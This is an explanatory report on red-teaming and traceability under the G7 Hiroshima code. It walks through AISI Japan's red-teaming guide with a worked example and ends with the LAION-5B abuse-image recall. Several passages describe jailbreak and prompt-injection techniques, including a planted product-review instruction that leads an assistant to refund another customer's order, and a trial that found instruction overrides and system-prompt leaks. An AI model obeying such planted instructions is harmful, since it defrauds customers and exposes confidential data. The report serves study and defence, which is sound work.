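# Red-teaming and traceability for AI developers under voluntary international frameworks

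## What the Hiroshima code and similar texts ask of AI developers

The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (the Hiroshima code) lists eleven actions that the G7 governments ask developers of the most capable AI systems to take. The G7 is a forum of seven large democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) in which the European Union also takes part. The actions range from cybersecurity and privacy to the use of AI against climate change. The first includes two requests that bear on whether anyone can know that a system is safe. Developers should test their systems by methods such as red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm. They should also work towards traceability, the ability to reconstruct from records which data, steps and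 decisions produced a system.

### From the Hiroshima summit to the code

The code grew out of the G7 summit in Hiroshima in May 2023. In their communiqué, the leaders told their ministers to set up a working group on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). The group was to work with the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, and the Global Partnership on AI.

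Two months later the US government published promises it had obtained from seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) also committed the administration to working with allies on an international code of conduct, and much of the American wording reappears in the G7 text. The G7's ministerial statement of 7 September 2023 set out ten draft principles, several close to the White House list. The draft did not mention red-teaming or traceability.

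On 30 October, the G7 leaders (2023) welcomed two documents. The shorter one, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*, already includes the sentence on traceability. The code expands on the same eleven headings and adds secure test environments, repeated checkpoints, a list of risks and a request to publish red-teaming results.

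The G7 calls the code "voluntary guidance", and the text sets no deadline or penalty. The G7 wants organisations to follow the code's actions while governments develop more lasting and detailed rules, which each jurisdiction may do in its own way.

*Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025) classes the code as soft law and describes several ways it could still have an effect. Companies may base their internal governance on it or follow it because they expect regulation, the parties to a contract may refer to it, and a court may weigh it when deciding whether a company was negligent. These effects are plausible, but the argument is about soft law in general, and each effect depends on someone, such as a customer, legislator or judge, using the code.

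### Action 1, clause by clause

Action 1 of the G7 text calls on developers to identify, evaluate and mitigate risks throughout a system's life, both before and after release. It also calls for "diverse internal and independent external testing measures", using a combination of methods "such as red-teaming".

A developer's own staff carry out internal testing, and people from outside carry out external testing. External testing is independent only if the developer controls neither the method nor the findings. A consultancy is external but not independent if the developer decides what it tests and may withhold its report. The code uses the word "independent" but does not set this criterion, so developers can interpret the word loosely when describing their own testing.

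The words "such as" also make red-teaming only one example of a method, so a developer that used other methods and never red-teamed could plausibly claim to have followed the sentence. The White House text was firmer. In it, the companies committed to red-teaming itself, both internal and external, for every major public release of a model more powerful than those then on the market, and to drawing on independent experts.

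Testing should take place in "secure environments". The G7 does not explain the phrase, but the likely reason is that testing can itself cause harm. A tester who tries to extract instructions for a weapon may succeed, and a model that can use tools may do real damage if the tester has connected it to real systems. Developers should also repeat the tests at "several checkpoints", especially before release, because further training, new tools and changed safeguards can all invalidate earlier results. The developer decides how many checkpoints to have and what should trigger one.

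Then comes a list of risks to which testers should attend. Set beside the American list of three months earlier, it shows how the drafters worked:

| Risk | White House commitments, July 2023 | Hiroshima code, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Biological, chemical and radiological | Adds nuclear weapons and mentions non-state actors |
| Cyberattack | Help with finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | Almost the same words |
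| Tools and physical systems | Tool use, control of physical systems | Adds interference with critical infrastructure |
| Self-copying | Models that copy themselves | Adds models that train other models |
| Harm to people and society | Bias and discrimination | Adds breaches of law, including data protection |
| Democracy and human rights | Not on the list | Disinformation, loss of privacy |
| Chain reactions | Not on the list | One event that spreads to a whole city, sector or community |

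The G7 version lists more risks than the American text, but the promise in it is weaker. The companies at the White House said they would give these risks "significant attention", while in the G7 version organisations "commit to devote attention" to them "as appropriate". The verb "commit" is odd in a document that nobody has to sign. It is probably left over from the American text, in which seven companies had committed themselves.

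Under Action 1 of the G7's Hiroshima code, developers "should seek to enable traceability" of datasets, processes and decisions made while building a system, in order to support testing. "Should" makes this advice, and "seek to" makes an honest attempt sufficient, even one that fails. "Enable" means making it possible to trace a system's history, which is less than actually keeping that history. The code is a little stricter about paperwork, since developers should document their measures and regularly update the technical documentation, but Action 1 does not require them to show these documents to anyone.

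A further qualification applies to all eleven actions, which organisations should follow in a manner "commensurate to the risks". This is sensible in principle, because the G7 addressed the code to university groups as well as large companies, and a group with a small model should not have to test like a company with a hundred million users. But the developer estimates the risk, so one that expects little danger may test little and then have little chance of finding out that it was wrong.

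### Red-teaming and benchmarks

Neither the code nor the White House commitments define red-teaming. In the commitments, the White House concedes that safety evaluation, including red-teaming, is still "an open area of scientific inquiry". The term is easiest to understand by comparison with the benchmark, the other common way of testing a model.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Suppose a developer writes 500 harmful requests, sends them to a chatbot and counts the refusals. If the chatbot refuses 490, it scores 98 per cent. Anyone with the same requests can repeat the test or run it on next year's model, so the scores are comparable. But the test covers only the 500 requests the developer thought of in advance, in the developer's own wording.

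A red-teamer starts with a harm in mind and no script. For example, she may want the chatbot to explain how to make a particular poison. When it refuses, she asks again in another language, then frames the request as a scene in a novel, then splits the question into six harmless-looking ones, then hides the instruction in a web page that she asks the chatbot to summarise. She uses each refusal to decide what to try next. If the thirtieth attempt works, she can describe a way past the chatbot's safeguards, which the developer can then try to block. A test score of 98 per cent would not have revealed it.

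The method's weakness comes from the same freedom. A red team's findings depend on its skill, time and access, for example whether it may test the model with the safeguards switched off. When a team reports that it found nothing, the system may be robust, or the team may have been tired, inexperienced or short of time. A reader can tell these apart only if the report gives the number of testers, their expertise, the hours they spent, the version they tested and what they were not allowed to try. Because the code does not define red-teaming, five employees typing rude questions for an afternoon and a group of virologists working for three months can both count under Action 1.

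### Datasets, processes and decisions

The code doesn't define traceability either, and says only that it should cover datasets, processes and decisions. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, gives a usable description in its guidance on accountability: a project team documents every stage, from collecting data and choosing a model to deploying, updating and retiring the system, in a form that others can access and understand. Within that work, datasets, processes and decisions call for quite different records.

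*Datasets.* When a supermarket learns that a batch of lettuce carries bacteria, the lot number on the bag leads back to the farm and forward to the other shops that sold it. Dataset traceability does the same for training data. It depends on provenance, the recorded origin and history of each piece of data: its source, its licence, the date of collection and any later changes. With such records a developer that learns of illegal images in a collection can find out which of its models trained on them. (The code itself uses "provenance" for something else, namely marks that identify AI-generated content.)

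Process records for an AI system show which version of the code ran and with what settings, which filters the developer applied to the data, and which tests it ran on which version of the model. If the system later fails, these records can help the developer decide where to look first. Recording which version was tested matters because a test of one version is poor evidence about a later one.

In AI development, the decisions worth recording include releasing a system despite a known weakness and removing a safeguard that annoyed users. A record of what was decided, who agreed to it and who advised against it can help show whether a later failure was bad luck or the result of an ignored warning. The OECD's commentary on its own principle, *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, lists documenting key decisions and, where justified, allowing an audit among the ways an organisation can show that it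 has acted responsibly.

An investigation usually needs all of these records. Suppose a chatbot recommends a fatal dose of a common medicine. Data records may lead investigators to a web page with a misplaced decimal point. Process records would show whether a filter should have caught the page and whether anyone tested the model on doses. Only decision records would show that a tester reported the problem in March and that a manager released the model anyway.

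The three nouns come from the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It is not legally binding, but the OECD expects the governments that adhere to it to do their best to follow it. Under the version in force when the G7 drafted the code, "AI actors should ensure traceability" throughout a system's lifecycle, so that people can analyse its outcomes and get answers to their inquiries.

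The G7 code keeps the nouns from the OECD's text on traceability but changes almost all the wording around them. It replaces "ensure" with "seek to enable", and the lifecycle with "system development", which leaves out what happens after release, although Action 2 does encourage developers to document the incidents that people report to them. In the code, traceability supports the developer's own testing, whereas the OECD meant it to serve anyone with a legitimate question. The OECD text was also qualified, since it called only for what was "appropriate to the context and consistent with the state of art".

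In 2019 the OECD put traceability under robustness, security and safety, right after a sentence about systems that should not pose unreasonable risks. Action 1 of the code follows the same order. In 2024 the OECD moved traceability to the principle on accountability, which it considered a better fit, but the code has kept the original order.

### What developers should publish, and what the G7 promised in return

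Under Action 3, developers should publish a transparency report for every significant new release. The G7's wording is again loose, saying that reports should include, "for example", details of the safety evaluations and the results of the red-teaming used to judge whether a system was fit to leave development. Companies usually put this material in a system card, a document they publish with a model to report its tests, limits and safeguards. The White House commitments contain a nearly identical item but use the term "adversarial testing".

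The Hiroshima code asks developers to publish their red-teaming findings, but not the records of data, processes and decisions that they keep for traceability. On training data, the code is weaker than the G7's own Guiding Principles. The Guiding Principles state that appropriate transparency of training datasets "should also be supported", while the corresponding action in the code lists transparency as one of several measures that developers "could include". Outsiders therefore have some published information about red-teaming but very little about traceability.

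The G7 also promised to develop proposals for "monitoring tools and mechanisms" to help organisations stay accountable, perhaps because it had seen a gap in the White House commitments. On the day those commitments were announced, the Associated Press reported in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (PBS, 2023) that some of them called for third-party oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

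The promise led to a public questionnaire, run by the OECD, which organisations fill in about themselves. *Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026) counted 31 reports under its second version between June and September 2026. The G7's ministerial declaration of 29 May 2026 praised the revised questionnaire but announced no change to the code, although the leaders had promised in 2023 to update the code as necessary.

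Newer texts go further, at least in writing. Six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on the Prime Minister of Canada's website and dated 9 November. The signatories cite the Hiroshima process as groundwork, agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format, and refer to "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". A shared public repository could hold red-teaming protocols. However, Canada and France were the only G7 countries among the first signatories.

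### A ladder of checks

Establishing whether a developer has done what these texts ask requires verification, meaning any check that a claim is true by someone other than whoever made it. Checks differ in who carries them out and how much that person can see. They can be ranked only roughly, because greater access does not always come with greater power. A regulator can force a company to answer, while an auditor the company has invited generally cannot.

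1. **Self-report.** The developer describes its own practice, as in the OECD questionnaire. This is not yet verification, but it puts a claim on record that others can test.
2. **Outside reading of public documents.** Researchers compare what a company has published with what it promised, for instance in the Seoul commitments of 2024, a set of safety pledges by AI companies. They can spot a missing report or a contradiction. Whether a test took place as described, they have to take on trust.
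3. **Government test.** An AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, tries the system out for itself. It no longer depends on the developer's account of how the model behaves, but a model's behaviour reveals little about where its data came from or who approved its release.
4. **Regulator.** A public authority can demand documents and impose penalties. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, like the Hiroshima code, but has such an authority behind it.
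5. **Audit.** An independent party examines the developer's claims in a structured way, with access to evidence that is not public, such as training logs, internal test reports and the minutes of release meetings. Red-teaming can be repeated by any skilled outsider with access to the model. Claims about traceability need someone who can open the files.

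## Red-teaming step by step: the Japanese AI Safety Institute's guide

The Hiroshima code mentions red-teaming but gives no method for it. Japan, which led the Hiroshima process as G7 president in 2023, has since published one through the Japan AI Safety Institute (AISI Japan), which the government set up in February 2024. *マルチターン自動レッドチーミングとAISI国際ネットワーク* (Semitsu, 2025), by a member of the institute's technical team, traces the institute to the Hiroshima discussions and to Britain's AI safety summit of November 2023.

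The institute published its guide in September 2024 and revised it after trying the method on a working system. The revised edition, AISI Japan's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025), is version 1.10, dated 31 March 2025. In August 2026 it was still the newest edition on the guide's web page, AISI Japan's *AIセーフティに関するレッドチーミング手法ガイド* (2024).

The guide is for companies that build or provide products based on large language models, and it covers the whole product, including databases, filters and plug-ins. A product can leak information even if its model is well tested, for instance because it lets the model read files that the user should not see. The method has fifteen steps, most of them advisory, grouped into planning, attacking and reporting.

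To see what they involve, suppose a furniture retailer is about to launch a customer-service assistant. It answers questions using the shop's help pages and product reviews, looks up orders, and can refund up to €100 without human approval. The retailer uses another company's language model over the internet. It has written the system prompt (the hidden instructions that tell the model how to behave) and filters that check inputs and outputs.

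### Planning: the team, the scope and the access

The manager responsible for the assistant, or the security department, writes a proposal stating the purpose, schedule, cost and staffing of the exercise, and senior management approves it. The approved proposal is the first record. The red team needs people who can plan and carry out attacks, and people who know the business. The retailer hires two outside security testers and adds its head of customer service and a consumer lawyer. Its contract with the testers covers confidentiality, security and liability, and bans subcontracting.

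AISI Japan wants the attack planner to be independent of the manager who runs the system. But the same manager allocates the budget, assigns the staff, may hire the outside red-teamers, checks their report for factual errors and writes the final version. So an exercise run this way is not independent, even when outsiders carry out every attack.

The team next collects diagrams of the system, the system prompt, a list of filters and permissions, and the results of any earlier red-teaming. It uses them to decide how much the testers may know:

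- In *black-box* testing they know nothing about the inside of the system, like most outside attackers.
- In *white-box* testing they know its design and can tailor their attacks to it, which puts the defences under more strain.
- *Gray-box* testing lies in between.

The retailer can show the testers its own code and system prompt, but not the inside of the other company's model. AISI Japan notes that black-box testing is basically the only option for a commercial model. The provider may also limit the number of queries and supply few logs, and nobody on the team can inspect the training data.

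The team must also choose where to attack. Attacking the live service tests the real defences but may disturb customers. A staging environment, a copy kept for tests, is safer but may behave differently. The retailer chooses a copy with invented customers and a refund tool that moves no money, which fits the G7's request for "secure environments". The team records all these choices in the red-teaming plan.

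Before the first attack, the team obtains test accounts, warns the departments that might notice something odd and, where necessary, has alarms switched off. It also agrees on when to stop and whom to contact about findings too urgent to wait for a report. A real attacker might strike while the alarms are off, so the team needs a way to tell its own attacks from someone else's. This stage produces a notice to the departments and a written escalation procedure.

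### Deciding what could go wrong

A risk scenario describes a possible harm, where in the system it would arise, and whom it would hurt. The attack planner explains which attacks are conceivable, the IT staff judge whether they would work on the system, and the managers and risk department estimate the damage. AISI Japan considers seven concerns essential: toxic output, misinformation and manipulation, fairness, high-risk or unintended use, privacy, security, and robustness against odd input.

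A companion document, AISI Japan's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety Detailed Explanation Document* (2025), offers a way to rank the scenarios. Feasibility and impact each get one to three points. An attack that anyone could carry out with common tools scores three for feasibility, and one that needs advanced expertise scores one. The team adds the two numbers: 5 or 6 is high, 3 or 4 medium, and 2 low. The retailer's list might look like this:

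| Risk scenario | Feasibility | Impact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer gets unsafe assembly advice for a cot | 3 | 3 | 6 (high) |
| A fraudster obtains a refund for someone else's order | 3 | 2 | 5 (high) |
| A stranger obtains a customer's home address | 2 | 3 | 5 (high) |
| A flood of long requests slows the service down | 2 | 2 | 4 (medium) |
| The assistant insults a customer | 2 | 1 | 3 (medium) |

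The red team leader decides which scenarios to test and writes down the reasons. These notes are among the most useful records for anyone checking the exercise later, because they include the risks the team considered and dropped.

The scoring suits a furniture shop better than a developer of the most capable models. The worst impact on the scale is a complete shutdown, a direct leak of secrets or severe disruption to the business. An attack that needs rare expertise can score at most 4, however severe its impact, so help with a biological weapon could be rated a medium risk. AISI Japan presents the formula as an example that organisations may replace. Developers who want to cover the weapons and self-copying models on the G7's list would have to replace it, and would also need other experts.

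### Planning and running the attacks

For each risk scenario, the planner writes one or more attack scenarios that set out where the attacker gets in, which methods they combine, and in what order. AISI Japan divides the attacker's path into three parts. First, hostile input has to get past the filters or into a document that the model will read. Second, the model has to produce something harmful. Third, that output has to pass the later checks and do damage. The team drops any scenario with an ethical, legal or social problem, but still includes the high-risk ones in the report so that readers know they were not tested.

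Testers first attack the model alone, using automated tools to send it many known attack prompts. For example, some prompts assign the model a role that conflicts with its rules, and others disguise a forbidden request in a format that the filters do not recognise. The tools often flag failed attacks as successful, so experts repeat the promising ones by hand. If the retailer's testers send 2,000 prompts, the tool might flag 40 as successful, and the experts might confirm six of those.

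The testers then use what they have learned to write step-by-step procedures for attacking the whole assistant. In one, a tester plants an instruction in a product review and then, as a customer, asks the assistant about that product. The assistant follows the planted instruction and tries to refund an order that does not exist. The refund tool rejects the request because it finds no such order, so the product blocks the attack despite the model's failure. The tester then changes the procedure to use another customer's real order number, and the tool approves the refund. Testing the model alone would have missed this flaw because it is in the tool, which never checks who placed the order.

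A language model can answer the same input differently each time, so a single failed attempt is weak evidence that an attack doesn't work. AISI Japan therefore advises teams to define success clearly and set the number of repeats accordingly. The retailer's testers count a success only when the tool approves a refund to someone other than the buyer. The attack works in three of their 20 attempts.

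AI agents that invent their own attacks are a middle option between human testers and tools that use a fixed list of prompts, though someone has to instruct and tune the agents. In 2025 the tools still handled multi-turn conversations poorly, and AISI Japan suggested running multi-turn attacks by hand. Semitsu reported that by July 2025 the institute was working on automated multi-turn attacks.

During the attacks, the team logs every prompt and reply, along with the settings, and takes screenshots of successful attacks. Afterwards it tells the other departments that it has finished and asks them to delete the test accounts and switch the alarms back on. The logs matter most here, because without them nobody can repeat an attack to check whether a repair worked.

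### Reporting and repair

The testing leads to two reports. The testers write the results report, which gives the dates, the conditions and the full list of scenarios. For each successful attack, it records the exact input and reply, why the attack counted as a success, and whether the system's operators noticed. The system's manager then writes the final report, which adds the likely damage to the business and proposes priorities. An auditor could compare the two reports to see whether a serious finding was toned down before it reached senior management.

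The next record is the improvement plan, which AISI Japan suggests dividing into emergency, provisional and fundamental measures. The retailer switches off automatic refunds the same day. A week later it makes the refund tool check that the person asking is the buyer, and over the following months it rebuilds the assistant so that it no longer treats text in a review as an instruction.

Once management has approved this plan, the red team disbands. To confirm that a repair has worked, the company may check settings, review documents or, "if necessary", attack again. This is a weak point because a company could declare a vulnerability fixed after reviewing only documents, when the people best able to test the repair have already left. The retailer keeps its testers for another day. They repeat the refund attack 20 times, it fails every time, and they file the new log with the old one.

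The G7 code mentions "several checkpoints" but specifies only one, the time before release. AISI Japan also recommends holding the first exercise before release, and repeating it when, for example, the developer retrains the model, changes the system prompt or adds a defence. A system that learns from its users also needs further tests.

None of these records is meant for the public. AISI Japan recommends strict security for the red-teaming report because an attacker could use it as a manual. A developer that wants to publish its results, as Action 3 of the code requests, would have to write a separate summary, and outsiders would have to trust it.

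### The institute's own trial

For the 2025 edition, the institute published sample records from an exercise on an internal chatbot that answers employees' questions by searching company documents. The final report, AISI Japan's *AIセーフティに関するレッドチーミング手法ガイド 別添* (2025), lists 17 people, eight of them on the red team, and a schedule spread over four calendar months. The team began with seven risk scenarios and turned them into 21 attack scenarios. It sent about 10,000 automated prompts to the model alone and then ran 100 procedures against the whole system:

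| Procedures | Run | Successful or possibly successful |
|---|---|---|
| As prepared in advance | 61 | 4 |
| Modified during the exercise | 12 | 1 |
| New, devised during the exercise | 27 | 2 |

The team traced the seven successes to three weaknesses. Users could override the chatbot's instructions, the system did not filter out confidential documents, and the chatbot might reveal its system prompt. The team rated the first two medium and the third low. The testers found the possible system prompt leak only through a procedure they devised during the exercise.

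The numbers do not measure how safe the chatbot was. The team had deliberately placed a wrongly filed confidential document and a contaminated one in the database so that some attacks would succeed. It also skipped three attack scenarios about documents that a user has no right to see. The notes in AISI Japan's companion document explain that the chatbot had no access rights to get around. One proposed repair was to add them, and the skipped attacks will be worth running once they exist.

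AISI Japan acknowledges that the team did not always prove that an attack had worked and did not check whether the chatbot's answers were true. It also acknowledges that the results do not rule out other weaknesses.

### What a clean result proves

If a red team makes 300 attempts and all of them fail, the statistical conclusion we can draw is weaker than "the system is safe" or even "nearly safe". Even that weaker conclusion depends on assumptions that red-teaming rarely meets.

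Let *p* be the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and assume for now that attempts are independent and *p* is the same for each. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so 300 in a row fail with probability (1 − *p*)^300. If *p* is 1 per cent, this is 0.99^300, or about 0.05. A system against which one attempt in a hundred succeeds would therefore still pass this test about one time in twenty. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, 300 failures rule out success rates above roughly 1 per cent, but not lower ones.

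The rule of three is a general shortcut for finding the upper limit for *p*, which is about 3/*n* after *n* failures and no success. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For the retailer's 20 failed repeats, the rule gives 15 per cent, which was also the success rate before the repair (three attempts in 20). The repair has probably helped, since a system with that rate would block all 20 attempts only about 4 per cent of the time, but the testers cannot say that the attack no longer works.

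At a 1 per cent success rate per attempt, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). After 500 attempts, the chance is above 99 per cent. To show that someone with 100 attempts has at most a 1 per cent chance of getting through, a red team would need around 30,000 attempts without a success.

| Failed attempts, no success | Upper limit per attempt | Upper limit over 100 attempts |
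|---|---|---|
| 300 | about 1% | about 63% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | about 10% |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | about 1% |

Even these limits can mislead, because red-team attempts are not independent random draws. Many are variations on one idea. If 300 attempts consist of ten techniques in 30 wordings each, and a filter that stops one wording usually stops the other 29, the team has learned little more than it would from ten attempts. The upper limit for ten is about 26 per cent. (The rule of three gives 30, but it is rough for such small numbers.)

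Testers also can't draw a random sample of attacks, because there is no fixed population to draw from. They try the methods they know and those that seem promising. Real attackers do the same, but they know other methods, and a method that works soon spreads. Once somebody posts a reliable attack on a forum, the success rate for everyone who copies it may be close to 100 per cent, whatever rate the red team measured.

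Testers' success rate may also overstate the danger in everyday use, because skilled testers choose harder attacks than ordinary customers would. And the 63 per cent holds only if each attempt is independent of the others. If one prompt in a hundred always works and the other 99 never do, an attacker who picks one prompt at random and repeats it 100 times still has a 1 per cent chance of success.

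A successful attack proves that a weakness exists without any of these assumptions, and anyone with the log and the same version of the system can try to repeat it. Red-teaming is therefore much better at showing that a system is unsafe than at showing that it is safe. AISI Japan similarly notes that a team has limited time and resources, and that the failure of all its attacks does not guarantee that real attackers will fail.

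### Different teams, different results

Recent research suggests that who attacks can matter more than how many attempts they make. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve published defences against attacks on language models. The reported attack success rates for most of them were near zero, but the original tests had mainly shown that weaker attacks failed. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, using both automated search and human testers, they broke most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time.

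Red-teaming results also depend on the number of attempts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a public contest in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules. More than 60,000 succeeded, or about 3 per cent. When the researchers turned the strongest attacks into a benchmark, nearly all the agents they tested broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 queries. A report that gave only the contest's average success rate would make the agents look much safer than they were.

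Changing the definition of success can change a result even if the system stays the same. Suppose an attack works 2 per cent of the time. A team that tries each harmful request once will report a success rate of about 2 per cent. If it tries each request 50 times and counts a success if any attempt works, it will report about 64 per cent. Chouldechova and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of attack success rates use rates that, like these, don't measure the same thing. They also stress that two rates are comparable only if the teams tested for the same harm and judged the replies in a valid way.

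Choosing which harms to test is partly a matter of judgement. In the sample worksheet for its trial, AISI Japan gave fairness and high-risk use a lower priority because only employees would use the chatbot. That is reasonable for an internal tool, but a retailer that copied the worksheet for a public-facing assistant might never test whether the assistant treats customers with foreign names worse. A clean report would then not cover discrimination, and a reader who did not know the list of scenarios could not tell that it had been left out.

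### The charge of "security theater"

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?*, Feffer, Sinha, Deng and colleagues (2024) compared public examples of red-teaming with the research literature. They found little agreement on its purpose, what to test, who should do it, or what should happen to the findings. They concede that companies may well do useful work in private, but argue that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to security theatre, which means measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer.

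Practitioners reply that critics expect the wrong thing of red-teaming. *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel et al., 2025), a paper from Microsoft, argues that red-teaming is not safety benchmarking and that the work of securing a system is never complete. Red-teaming is valuable because it finds new kinds of failure, and because repeated rounds of attack and repair make attacks more expensive. Microsoft has an interest in this view, but the argument does not depend on trusting the company. The retailer's assistant no longer hands out other people's refunds, which is a gain even if other weaknesses remain.

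The Japanese guide answers another part of the criticism. A team that follows it has to decide its purpose, scope and methods in advance, and it leaves records from the first proposal to the last repair. This makes it harder to pass off an empty exercise as a serious one, at least to someone who can read the records. The charge of theatre is strongest when a company tells the public that it has "red-teamed" a product and discloses nothing else. Red-teaming still holds up fairly well as a way to find and repair faults.

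### Towards a common standard

An international standard could at least settle what a red-team report must contain. By early 2026 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its partner for electrical technology, the IEC, had begun work on a standard for AI red-teaming but had not published it. ETRI, a South Korean state research institute, proposed the standard, ISO/IEC 42119-7. It is a planned part of the series ISO and the IEC are developing on AI testing, ISO/IEC 42119, whose overview appeared in 2025.

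South Korea's science ministry and its internet security agency published a guide to AI security red-teaming on 7 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Korea Ministry of Science and ICT and Korea Internet and Security Agency* (2026). In the same month, AISI Japan (2026) revised its companion guide on what to evaluate, adding items for AI agents, which can take actions as well as answer questions. It has not yet revised the red-teaming guide to match, although an assistant that can issue refunds already has some of the powers that make agents risky.

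## Tracing datasets: the LAION-5B recall

A red team can show that an image generator produces illegal pictures, but someone has to examine the training data to learn whether the developer trained it on any. In 2023 researchers examined LAION-5B, a public list of about 5.8 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption, and found links to images of child sexual abuse. LAION, a German non-profit, had compiled the list in 2022, and developers had used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, a popular family of image generators. LAION withdrew the list and published a cleaned version eight months later, but by then the Stable Diffusion models were in circulation.

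### How outsiders found the images

LAION collected the addresses and captions of images from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and used software to discard pairs that did not match. Anyone who wanted to train a model downloaded this list and fetched the images from the original websites, because the dataset contained no images.

LAION had filters against illegal content, but people in the field suspected that some had slipped through. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports that LAION's leaders discussed the possibility in public chats as early as 2021. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) mentions warnings in developers' forums from April 2023. Nobody had counted the images, partly because ordinary researchers may not lawfully search for them.

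In September 2023 a researcher who had noticed keywords in LAION-5B's image descriptions tipped off David Thiel, chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university group that studied online harm (Fortune, 2023). Thiel explained in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, how his team could search the dataset without looking at the pictures. The team sent links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches an image, computes a fingerprint and compares it with those of known abuse images. These fingerprints are perceptual, meaning they stay much the same if someone resizes a picture.

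The tipster's sample produced no matches. Checking the whole list at the service's limit of about five queries a second would have taken some 37 years, so Thiel's team began with the most suspicious entries and used confirmed matches to choose further candidates. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which is allowed to view such material, checked the results.

Thiel published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* on 20 December 2023. The team had found 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and outside experts had confirmed 1,008 of them, about one for every six million links in the dataset. The true number was probably higher, because about 30 per cent of the links the team checked were dead, and those images may still have been online when developers trained their models. Thiel's gut feeling was that the total could be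 two to five times what he had found.

### The withdrawal and the cleaned version

LAION took the dataset down on 19 December 2023 and urged everyone with a copy to delete or clean it. It complained that it had learned of the findings from a journalist only a day before publication, whereas security researchers normally warn the owner first. The complaint is fair, although the tipster had gone to Stanford after failing to get anyone to act.

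Thiel had expected the cleaning to be simple, but repositories for datasets like this one log every change. Such logs normally help people trace data, but an entry recording the deletion of a few thousand links would have given the public a list of links to abuse images.

LAION could check the images without opening any links because it had computed a fingerprint of each one in March 2023, to prevent anyone from secretly replacing the picture behind a link. It compared these fingerprints with 16.2 million supplied by the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, and about 3,000 from Thiel. The dated protocol that LAION (2024) published with the new version lists 1,129 matches from the Canadian list, 18 from the British one and 1,714 from Thiel's. LAION gives a lower total of 2,236, presumably because the lists overlap.

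LAION calls this figure a strict upper bound because many of the links were probably dead, but the bound applies only to images that those organisations already knew about. The matching also relied on exact fingerprints, so it could have missed a resized copy of a known image.

LAION released the cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, in two versions on 30 August 2024. Besides the matches, it had removed about 65 million links from the first version and 176 million from the second, most of them to legal images that its filters rated as suspicious or explicit. Anyone with an old copy can compare the lists and delete whatever is missing from the new one. LAION considers it safe to allow this comparison because the few illegal links are hard to find among millions of others.

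Thiel said that LAION could have excluded all the known images from the start if it had consulted a child-protection organisation. LAION now advises anyone building a dataset from the web to obtain fingerprint lists from such organisations.

### What the recall could not reach

Deleting a link does not change a model already trained on the image. Training adjusts a model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, and no file inside the model corresponds to a single image. The surest remedy is to train a new model on clean data, but this does not remove copies of the old one that people have downloaded.

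Stable Diffusion 1.5 was such a model. Thiel estimated that people had built thousands of other models on top of it, many of them to produce explicit images. In August 2024 he praised LAION's improvements but called for the withdrawal of the "tainted models", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. That week the company Runway removed an older version of Stable Diffusion from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The removal had little effect on existing copies. In a case study published by Partnership on AI (2024) that November, the child-safety organisation Thorn reported that models based on version 1.5 were still the most popular tool for making child abuse images in abusers' dark-web communities.

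It is uncertain how much the illegal training images contributed to this. An image model trained on both pictures of children and adult pornography can combine the two to generate abuse images without having seen any. Thiel acknowledged this in his report, and judged only that the abuse images probably had some influence as well. Tracing can show that an item was in the training data, but measuring its effect would take another experiment, such as training a second model without it.

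Thiel could do this work only because LAION had published its list. He suspected that other image generators had the same problem to varying degrees, but nobody outside the companies could check. He also noted that newer versions of Stable Diffusion came with less information about their training. Openness puts those who practise it at a disadvantage, since LAION had to answer in public for a fault that a company with a secret dataset could have kept quiet.

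### What a usable record contains

The Hiroshima code's request for traceability of datasets does not specify any fields. The LAION case suggests a minimum. For a single photograph in a collection of bird pictures, the record might look like this:

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Web address of the photo | Find the owner and other copies |
| Date | Collected on 3 May 2025 | Establish which terms applied that day |
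| Licence | Free to use with credit | Check whether training was allowed |
| Filters | Passed privacy filter 2.1 | Find everything that a faulty filter let through |
| Version | In 1.0 and 1.1, not in 2.0 | Find the affected releases |
| Hash | Begins d7a8fbb3 | Confirm that a file is the same one |

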